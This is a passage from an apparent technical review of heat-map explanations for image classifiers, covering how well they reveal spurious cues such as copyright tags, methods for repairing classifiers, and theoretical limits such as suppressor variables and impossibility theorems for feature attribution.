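spurious score = P(prediction with the cue = class *j*, given that the prediction without it ≠ *j*)

If a network classifies 500 hand radiographs into other age groups and 450 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all cues and classes. The score is measured by editing many pictures, so it does not depend on a heat map. The horse researchers ran the same kind of test when they added the copyright tag to a picture of a sports car, but they did it only once, so the horse classifier's spurious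 score is unknown.

The study compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues interpret 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- **Known cue.** How similar is a spurious network's map of a picture with the cue to an ideal map that marks only the cue? A high value is good.
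- **Cause for concern.** How similar are the maps of a spurious and a normal network for a picture without the cue? A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would warn a user.
- **False alarm.** How similar are the maps of a normal and a spurious network for a picture with the cue? A high value is bad, because the normal network would appear to use the cue too.

The table gives the results for hand radiographs.

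| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

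The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they failed to reveal the background blur. Even someone who suspected the blur would hardly have recognised it in these maps.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps don't alert users to a cue they don't know about. The values support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class anyway. For the other three methods, the values for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three collections. That is roughly weak similarity on the study's scale, so the maps of spurious and normal networks did differ on ordinary pictures.

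That difference may not warn a user either, because someone with only one network has no other map to compare. Two normal networks with different random starts might also produce maps that differ this much, but the study doesn't report their difference. The measure can't show whether the maps contain a usable sign of the fault.

The evidence for false alarms is stronger. The study also compared the normal networks' maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For dog photographs, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81, almost the same as for the networks that relied on the tag (0.71 to 0.88). With plain gradients, the normal networks scored slightly higher (0.76 compared with 0.71). This agrees with the 2026 watermark experiment, in which the mark stood out whether or not a network had learned to use it.

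### People who were told and people who were not

Similarity between maps is only a substitute for what people would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

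Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw explanations from either TCAV or influence functions, and the rest saw no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as floppy ears. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
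|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The study concludes that no method was effective for people who didn't know about the cue, because none of these groups clearly rejected the spurious model. Only the group that knew about the cue and used TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

People who had been told nothing gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation, a statistically significant difference. They gave the normal model a median rating of 4 in both cases. Heat maps therefore seem to have reduced trust only in the spurious model. Influence functions lowered both ratings, which looks more like general doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team whose members all answered 3 might well put the model into use. The result supports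 a narrower conclusion than the study's own: the maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model.

An older experiment had a more encouraging result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw LIME explanations that marked the snow.

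| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the task was much easier than finding an unknown cue. Snow was visible in many of the pictures, both errors pointed to it, and almost half of the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. The study had no separate group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from being asked twice.

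### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that a map may contain signs of a cue even if people can't see them. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, trained to predict from an explanation whether the network being explained relied on a planted cue.

For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new pictures. The Explainer Divergence Score is the second classifier's accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing.

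The experiments used two collections of artificial pictures, dSprites (flat white shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured solid objects). The next table gives the scores for integrated gradients. The third column covers only pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. The last column gives the cause-for-concern measure for the same networks.

| Collection and cue | Score, all pictures | Score, unrelated pictures without the cue | Cause for concern |
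|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% | 59% | 0.88 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% | 69% | 0.88 |
| dSprites, noise | 72% | 61% | 0.88 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.81 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.85 |

For 3dshapes, the cause-for-concern values indicate high similarity, so by that measure the maps would give no warning. Yet the second classifier could almost always tell the networks apart. Maps can therefore be structurally very similar and still contain information about the fault. Cardozo and colleagues found another weakness when they tested the measures on invented explanations. Heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the perfect score of 1, while their Explainer Divergence Score was 51%.

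The reply corrects the measurements, but it doesn't give people a way to find an unknown cue. The second classifier was trained on the maps of 70 networks that relied on the same cue, so the cue was unknown only to an imagined user. Someone who can train those networks already knows what to look for. A more relevant test would train the second classifier on maps from networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on maps from networks that rely on noise. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the information in the maps, and they leave extracting it to future research.

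### Why the tag could be found

The horse case is compatible with the results for planted cues because about a fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag, so the researchers saw maps of pictures with the cue. The cause-for-concern measure corresponds to looking only at the other four fifths. To confirm a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for pictures that contain it and for the class that goes with it, as happened in the horse case.

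The copyright tag was also a small, visible object, like the planted hospital tag that the maps marked fairly well, and unlike the blur. It was nearly always at the bottom or in the lower left corner, so it stood out on the average map and formed groups in SpRAy. If it had appeared in random places, its relevance would have spread thinly across the average map, and the 20-by-20 grids would have had little in common.

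SpRAy may fail to separate a cue that is very rare or very common. If it links each map to six neighbours, a group needs at least seven maps to be completely separate, which is over 2% of a class with 300 pictures. Maps that show a rarer cue will always have links to maps outside their group. If every horse picture had contained the tag, the maps might have formed a single group with no jump in the eigenvalues. A person would then have had to notice the tag by looking at the maps, though almost any of them would have shown it.

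A hospital that buys a finished classifier may have none of these advantages. If the training radiographs contained another hospital's tag and the buyer's radiographs do not, the buyer's heat maps cannot highlight the tag, however many the hospital groups and inspects. The hospital would learn more by measuring the classifier's accuracy on its own labelled radiographs, the kind of test that exposed the COVID-19 networks.

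## Repairing a classifier that relies on a spurious cue

A hospital that finds its classifier depends on another hospital's tag can discard the classifier or try to repair it. Heat maps can help by showing which training pictures contain the cue and where it is. Some repairs also train the network to reduce the attributions on the cue.

### Cleaning or rebalancing the pictures

The simplest repair is to delete every training picture that contains the cue and train a new classifier. For the horse classifier, this would remove about a fifth of the horse pictures. Erasing only the tag would keep these pictures, but an opaque tag destroys the pixels beneath it, so someone would have to make up replacements. Anders and colleagues therefore suggest adding the cue to pictures that lack it. If a fifth of the pictures in every class have a copyright tag, the tag no longer indicates a horse.

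The researchers tried this on their coloured digits. When every test digit had the colour, some networks classified only about 10% correctly. They then continued training the networks with a fifth of all digits coloured, whatever their class. Afterwards, every network did almost as well when all the test digits had the colour as on the ordinary test set, where accuracy was about 99%.

On ImageNet, the benefit varied by cue. With the jigsaw pattern added to every test picture, the repaired network got about 50% right, while the accuracy of a network given the same amount of ordinary extra training collapsed. For the garbage truck watermark, the repair barely improved accuracy, because the watermark had done little harm. But the heat maps showed clearly less relevance on the watermark after the repair, so the repair looked much more effective in the heat maps than in the accuracy test.

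### Penalising attribution on the cue

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the pictures alone and changed the quantity that training minimises. A person first marks the pixels that should not matter, such as those of a tag. The network then learns by reducing

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σₚ (Aₙₚ · ∂/∂xₙₚ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where *n* runs over the pictures, *k* over the classes and *p* over the pixel values.

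- **Right answers.** The first term is the usual training error. yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the network's probability for the class. A picture adds 0.11 if the correct class gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gets 0.1.
- **Right reasons.** Aₙₚ is 1 for marked pixel values and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how fast the log-probabilities, added up over the classes, change with that value. With λ₁ = 1,000, a marked value with a derivative of 0.05 adds 1,000 × 0.0025 = 2.5, while an unmarked value adds nothing.
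- **Small weights.** The third term keeps the network's internal numbers θ small, a standard way to discourage it from memorising the training pictures.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the squares were marked for the penalty, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on ordinary digits.

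Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by measuring accuracy on held-out pictures, but those pictures may contain the same spurious cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. Setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but with a far larger penalty the network could only guess.

Marking the pictures takes work. In an experiment with tiny artificial pictures, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, 5% of the collection, to make a network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them. When nobody knows what to mark, they suggest training a second network with a penalty on the pixels that had the largest gradients in the first, then letting an expert choose between the two. For the digits with squares, the second network already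 recovered the normal accuracy.

However, this penalty can fail if the horse score reaches its maximum at the faintest trace of a tag, because marking a fully visible tag then adds no penalty. Anders and colleagues also cite evidence that a network's maps can be manipulated without changing its predictions, and conclude that such penalties don't guarantee a real correction. The recovery in test accuracy, rather than the smaller gradients, makes the result with the grey squares convincing.

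### Suppressing the cue's direction

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. If pictures with a tag lie to one side of pictures without it, the direction between the two groups represents the tag. Anders and colleagues find this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the groups, using pictures from a single class. They then insert an extra step after that layer:

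h(x) = x − v(v · x) + v(v · z)

Here x is the picture's list of numbers, v is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average list for pictures without the cue. The step moves every picture to the same position along v, leaves its position in all other directions unchanged, and requires no retraining of the network.

Suppose a layer has one unit for letters and one for horse shapes, and the average untagged horse picture is z = (0, 5). If the tag's direction is (1, 0), the repair moves a tagged horse at (10, 5) to (0, 5), as it should. But if the tagged pictures also show clearer horses, the estimated direction might be (0.8, 0.6). The repair then moves an untagged picture of a very clear horse from (0, 10) to (−2.4, 8.2), which removes some evidence of a horse. It also moves an empty field from (0, 0) to (2.4, 1.8), which adds some.

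Anders and colleagues found that all the ImageNet pictures of stoles with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so they could not use these examples to separate the corners from the garment. When they suppressed the direction meant to represent the corners in a late layer, the stole lost most of the relevance and the corners gained some. When they did this in an earlier layer, the corners lost relevance as intended. In general, simple cues were easier to suppress in early layers, and complex ones, such as mannequin heads, in later layers.

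Some of the researchers' measurements overstate how well suppression works. To test the suppression of mannequin heads, they added the cue's direction to the network's internal values and then removed it. In one layer, the average score of the correct class (out of 1) fell from 0.91 to 0.48 after the addition and recovered to 0.87 after the removal. Removing what they had just added was almost certain to restore the score, whether or not the direction represented mannequin heads. The coloured digits provide a fairer test, because the researchers added the cue to the pictures, not to the network's internal values. Suppression improved accuracy on those pictures, while suppressing a random direction made it much worse.

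*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes limiting the damage to useful features by suppressing a cue only under certain conditions, such as when attributions show that the cue is relevant to the prediction. This leaves most pictures without the cue unaffected, but the prediction goes uncorrected if the attributions miss the cue.

### Training on generated counterexamples

The repairs so far mostly require someone to know the cue. Bender and colleagues developed one that does not, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

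1. For each picture, an image generator makes a slightly altered version that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. A teacher, who can be a person, judges whether the altered picture really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, it joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

In one experiment, a classifier had to recognise smiling faces, and a copyright tag was usually more opaque on the smiling ones. The generator could change the classifier's output from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the tag without changing the mouth. A teacher would reject that change, and the classifier would get a new training picture of a serious face with an opaque tag, a combination its training set lacked. The method can therefore work even if the original training set has no such pictures.

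The repair depends on both the teacher and the generator. When a teacher accepted or rejected pictures at random, accuracy fell to chance. On simple pictures of squares, accuracy was 94.5% with the preferred generator but 51.1% with an older one, the same as before the repair.

### Comparing repairs when counterexamples are scarce

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repairs on five image collections. The spurious cues were the brightness of the background behind a small square, the opacity of a watermark on smiling faces, gender in pictures of blond people, the colour cast of tissue images from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles in a task that classified their stage of growth.

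For all but the follicles, the researchers made two versions with 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in 50% of one class and 2% of the other. Each rare combination of class and cue therefore had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures for choosing settings.

Besides CFKD and the suppression of a direction, they tested three methods:

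- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from the four combinations of class and cue.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to combinations with large errors.
- **A direction penalty** retrains the network to make its output less sensitive to the cue's direction. It resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty, but applies to a direction inside the network instead of to marked pixels.

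The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations. A classifier that followed only the cue would score 98% on the symmetric training pictures but 50% on this measure, because it would get two combinations right and two wrong.

| Collection | Before | CFKD | Suppression | Direction penalty | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
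| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
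| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD did best in six of the nine cases, but it failed on the asymmetric tissue images, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Its average accuracy can also be high when accuracy for one group is low. On the symmetric watermark pictures, accuracy for the worst combination rose from 7.3% to only 51.2%.

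The comparison is not fully independent, because Delzer and Bender also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and five of the nine CFKD results are identical to those in that paper. The comparison also used a network trained on balanced pictures in place of the human teacher. A user who had those pictures could train the classifier on them directly, so the results show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher.

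The methods also need different kinds of labels. In most collections, reweighting used 32 pictures with known cues and achieved little, partly because the networks had already memorised those pictures. With 372 pictures of follicles, it gained ten points. Group DRO needs a cue label for every training and validation picture. CFKD needs no cue labels, but with four altered versions of each picture, a human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 pictures. The study did not vary the number of labels within a collection, so it doesn't establish a minimum for any method.

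Delzer and Bender also tried to get the labels from SpRAy's groups of heat maps, but obtained usable ones in only five of the nine cases. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the groups by hand. For the symmetric watermark pictures, SpRAy's version of one rare group had 30 members instead of ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. The direction penalty reached 57.0% with these labels, compared with 68.7% with the true ones. Another candidate setting would have done about as well as with the true labels, but it wasn't chosen because validation pictures were mislabelled.

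### When the heat moves but the evidence does not

After a repair, a new heat map can show whether the bright area has moved to the object, but this may not mean that the map is more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps that locate the object better are also more faithful, in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with three types of tumour that radiologists had outlined. They compared two networks, neither of which used the outlines in training. One had ordinary training, and the other also had to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when a scan was flipped or cropped. They averaged the results over five splits, keeping each patient's scans together.

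| Measure | Ordinary training | With map consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heat moved towards the tumours, but one removal test improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores differed about as much between splits as between networks. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that the maps became more or less faithful. It covers one collection and one random start, and its training method rewards consistency instead of penalising a known cue. But the warning that a better-looking map may not be more faithful applies at least as much to a penalty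 on the map itself, because such training directly rewards a map that looks right.

Even a heat map that highlights the tumour would not be enough to show that a network relies on it. Earlier work found that the tumour type in this collection of scans can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, although the map's brightest point was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. An edit test could establish whether the networks needed the tumour.

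### Judging a repair and its cost

Accuracy on pictures where the cue is absent or appears with the wrong class shows whether a repair worked. A heat map can mislead, because the bright patch over the cue can disappear while the network still relies on the cue, or remain after a successful repair. In the 2026 watermark experiment, for example, the mark stayed bright on the maps of networks whose accuracy hardly depended on it.

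For the horse classifier, the test needs four groups of pictures that played no part in the repair. Tagged pictures without horses may have to be made by editing, like the sports car. This invented example shows the share of correct answers before and after two possible repairs:

| Test pictures | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses with a tag | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| Horses without a tag | 80% | 80% | 65% |
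| Other pictures with a tag | 40% | 94% | 94% |
| Other pictures without a tag | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both repairs stop the tag from making the classifier report horses that aren't there. Repair A lowers accuracy for tagged horses, which is no reason for concern because some of the earlier correct answers came from the tag. Anders and colleagues likewise expect measured accuracy to fall after a successful repair if the test set still contains the cue. Repair B also lowers accuracy for untagged horses, so it must have removed something that helped the classifier recognise the animals. Average accuracy over the four groups still rises from 78% to 81%, so this damage would not be visible in the average.

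A feature can also be a spurious cue for one class and proper evidence for another. If a classifier has separate classes for boats and lakes, suppressing water for both may help it recognise boats on trailers but make lakes harder to recognise. The direction penalty can be limited to particular classes, while ordinary suppression affects them all. Even for boats, the repair might improve accuracy on the boatyard's pictures but reduce it on someone's holiday pictures, so each user should test the repaired classifier on their own pictures.

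## Whether a map gives the model's reasons

Testing a classifier on the right pictures can show whether a repair worked, without any heat map. It is harder to use a map to explain to a doctor or a court why the classifier made one particular decision. Many of the faults described so far belong to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Other limits are more basic, because they concern what numbers laid over a picture can express and what anyone may conclude from them.

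### Where the evidence is and what it is

A bright area on a horse's flank could mean that the classifier responded to the outline of the body, the texture of the coat or its brown colour, since all three are in the same pixels. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised this objection in a 2019 article against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She shows a photograph of a husky with two maps from the same network, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so they can't explain why the network would classify the photograph as one rather than the other.

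Some of this resemblance can come from the method, as with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class. But two correct maps can also look alike. If a network uses smooth water as evidence for both "boat" and "seaplane", both maps should mark the water.

Editing the image can show which property of the horse the classifier relies on. One can repaint the horse green, or smooth away its hair while keeping its colour and outline. However, someone has to think of each property first, and the heat map doesn't show which ones to try.

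The main reply is to attribute the score to concepts as well as places. Achtibat and colleagues did this in 2023 with Concept Relevance Propagation, an extension of LRP. As Schnake and colleagues describe it, the method passes relevance through one internal unit at a time, and a person works out what the unit stands for from the pictures that activate it most. Suppose the flank has a relevance of 6. Of that, 4 might have passed through a unit for short hair, 1.5 through a unit for curved outlines and 0.5 through a unit for brown.

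Naming the units is the weak step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. If a unit responds to both short hair and gravel, the pictures with the strongest responses might all show hair. A person would then name the unit after hair and mistake the gravel under a horse's hooves for evidence from its coat.

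The fixed list of visual patterns that Schnake and colleagues use avoids internal units. A patch of two pixels with brightness 5 and 3 shows what this adds. Suppose the classifier computes f = 2(x₁ − x₂) = 4. Gradient times input gives (10, −6), so both pixels look important. The same patch is also 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), an even brightness plus a contrast between left and right. To pass relevance from pixels to patterns, each pixel's relevance is multiplied by the fraction of its value that comes from the pattern:

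Brightness: (4/5) × 10 + (4/3) × (−6) = 0

Contrast: (1/5) × 10 + (−1/3) × (−6) = 4

The score depended only on the contrast between the two pixels, which the pixel map could not show. Editing the image to remove the contrast confirms this, since both pixels are then 4 and the score is 0.

The answer still depends on which patterns are on the list. If the list also contains (1, 0), a bright left pixel, the patch can be written as 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0), and the bright pixel gets all the credit instead of the contrast. The method favours descriptions with few and small coefficients, but that doesn't decide between these two, because each has two coefficients that add up to 5. Anything the list can't describe goes into a remainder, and relevance assigned to the remainder isn't linked to any concept. Attribution to concepts therefore answers part of the objection, but someone has to choose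 the concepts, and the classifier doesn't determine that choice.

### Scores that share an added term

Most maps explain a class score. But when a network sorts pictures into classes that exclude each other, its predictions depend only on how the scores compare. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities is

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every picture. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function of the pixels. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret used this argument in 2021 to question whether gradients of class scores explain a network at all.

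In this invented example, a picture contains hull, water and reeds in the amounts h = 2, w = 1 and r = 1. The second network adds 5r to both of the first network's scores.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat score | 2h + w = 5 | 2h + w + 5r = 10 |
| Seaplane score | h + 2w = 4 | h + 2w + 5r = 9 |
| Probability of "boat" | 73% | 73% |
| Gradient of the boat score (hull, water, reeds) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 5) |
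| Gradient of boat score minus seaplane score | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

The second network's gradient map for "boat" is brightest on the reeds, although the reeds have no effect on any probability. Integrated gradients and LRP have the same problem, since they divide up a score that includes the added term. The usual training error depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks, apart from any penalty on large weights.

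The reply is to explain a quantity that the added term can't change, such as the probability or the difference between two scores. In the example, the difference is also less misleading than the boat score alone. Water raises the boat score, but it raises the seaplane score more, so it counts against "boat" when the alternative is "seaplane".

Both remedies have drawbacks. The gradient of the probability almost vanishes when the classifier is confident. A difference requires a second class, and the map changes depending on which class is chosen. If "boat" were compared with "tractor", which gains nothing from water, the water would count in favour of "boat". Subtracting the average over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggested, also cancels the added term, but the map is then harder to interpret because it compares the class with an average rather than with a particular alternative.

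The objection doesn't apply to the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the copyright tag. Its horse score is compared with its own threshold, not with the scores for other classes, so adding 5 to it could change the result from "no horse" to "horse".

### Features that are used and features that are informative

Even a map that correctly explains the right quantity can mislead someone who takes a bright area as a sign of the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with a classifier of two inputs. In slightly different notation, the label s is either 1 or −1, and n is noise unrelated to it. The classifier receives

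x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

and computes f = x₁ − x₂ = s, which is always right. If s = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and gradient times input gives (4, −3). The second input gets a large credit, although it says nothing about the label.

The noise still makes x₂ useful to the classifier. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the best rule that uses only x₁ is right 63% of the time, and a rule that uses only x₂ is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A rule that uses both is right 100% of the time. The white paint and the sky in the earlier boat example work the same way.

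| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input at s = 1, n = 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Fall in the score if that input alone becomes 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Rise in the average squared error without that input | 10 | 9 |
| Covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows show what the classifier uses, and all give x₂ a large value. A map that highlights x₂ would therefore count as faithful under a removal test. The last row is the "pattern" method, proposed by Haufe and colleagues in 2014, which measures how each input varies with the output over many examples. It gives x₂ exactly 0, which is correct as a measure of how informative x₂ is but would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when x₂ changes.

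The effect of changing x₂ depends on how it changes. Editing x₂ alone from 3 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 4. If the noise itself changes from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5 and the score is still 1. In a photograph, the first change is like repainting the sky, and the second is like taking the picture at a different time of day. Haufe and colleagues use an equivalent example to ask what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Defining reliance by the effect of editing one feature while holding the rest fixed gives an answer, but people who read a map may have the other kind of change in mind.

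Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues propose the statistical association property as a minimum requirement for explanation methods. A method has this property if it assigns importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and many other methods lack it. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method needs this property to serve any of the main purposes of explanation, which are checking models and data, making scientific discoveries and finding out what to change in the world.

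Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a diabetes test in which patients ignore the instruction to skip breakfast. Apart from random variation, the blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 for a person with diabetes. A reading of 125 fits both someone with diabetes who ate nothing and someone without it who ate 100 grams. A good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when the patient has eaten a lot, and an attribution method gives carbohydrates a negative score. Someone could wrongly conclude from this that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

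*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the opposite mistake, in which a doctor rejects a sound model after seeing high importance assigned to a variable unrelated to the disease. According to the paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary greatly between applications.

One reply is that the requirement suits only some questions. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant", including having no statistical association with the outcome, no effect on the model's function and no causal effect. A method can correctly identify which features are irrelevant in one of these senses but not in another.

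A feature can also be informative but ignored by the model, which is the reverse of a suppressor. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) simulates such a feature. One measure gives it an importance of 1.28, because it is correlated with a feature the model uses, while another gives it exactly 0. The first kind of measure would assign importance to the copyright tag even in a network that recognised horses only by their shape, because a picture with a tag is more likely to show a horse and so to get a high horse score.

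Someone checking a classifier also has good reason to want the map to show suppressors. Suppose a new camera doubles the second measurement, so that x₂ = 2n. The classifier then computes s + n − 2n = s − n, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 63%. A map that left x₂ dark because it is uninformative would hide the cause. Haufe and colleagues could fairly answer that a bright x₂ wouldn't explain the danger either, because a suppressor and a spurious cue look the same on the map.

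The requirement can also exclude features that matter. Martin and Haufe point out that features may be informative only in combination. If two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is their product, neither alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. The statistical association property, if applied strictly to single features, would rule out crediting either one. Single pixels are rarely informative without their neighbours, so such cases could be common in photographs.

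Martin and Haufe's solution is to calculate importance using knowledge of which variables cause which. In the diabetes example, this correctly gives carbohydrates no importance. Doing the same for a photograph would require knowing how light, weather, objects and the camera together produce the pixels, and that knowledge is rarely available in a usable form.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

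The suppressor example concerns what a map implies about the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use a map to learn about the model itself, such as whether its output would change if a pixel became a little brighter. The paper proves that, for a large group of methods, conclusions drawn from the attributions alone are not guaranteed to be better than random guesses.

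The theorem rests on four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the score for the picture and the average score for the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
- **A distant baseline.** The baseline has at least some values outside the range of changes in question.
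- **A flexible type of model.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two. An example with a single pixel shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and we want to know whether the score would change if the brightness moved anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

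| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: min(1, 2.5x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 2x | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C: always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds to the change. Models A and C behave identically in the relevant range, but their attributions differ. A complete method's attributions must add up to the whole rise in the model's output from the baseline, so they depend on how the model behaves on inputs far from the picture. Linearity allows the same construction for one pixel among many.

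The formal result concerns any rule for deciding from an attribution whether a model has some behaviour. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence. Both are worst cases over all the models allowed. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the map and answers "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already reaches this limit.

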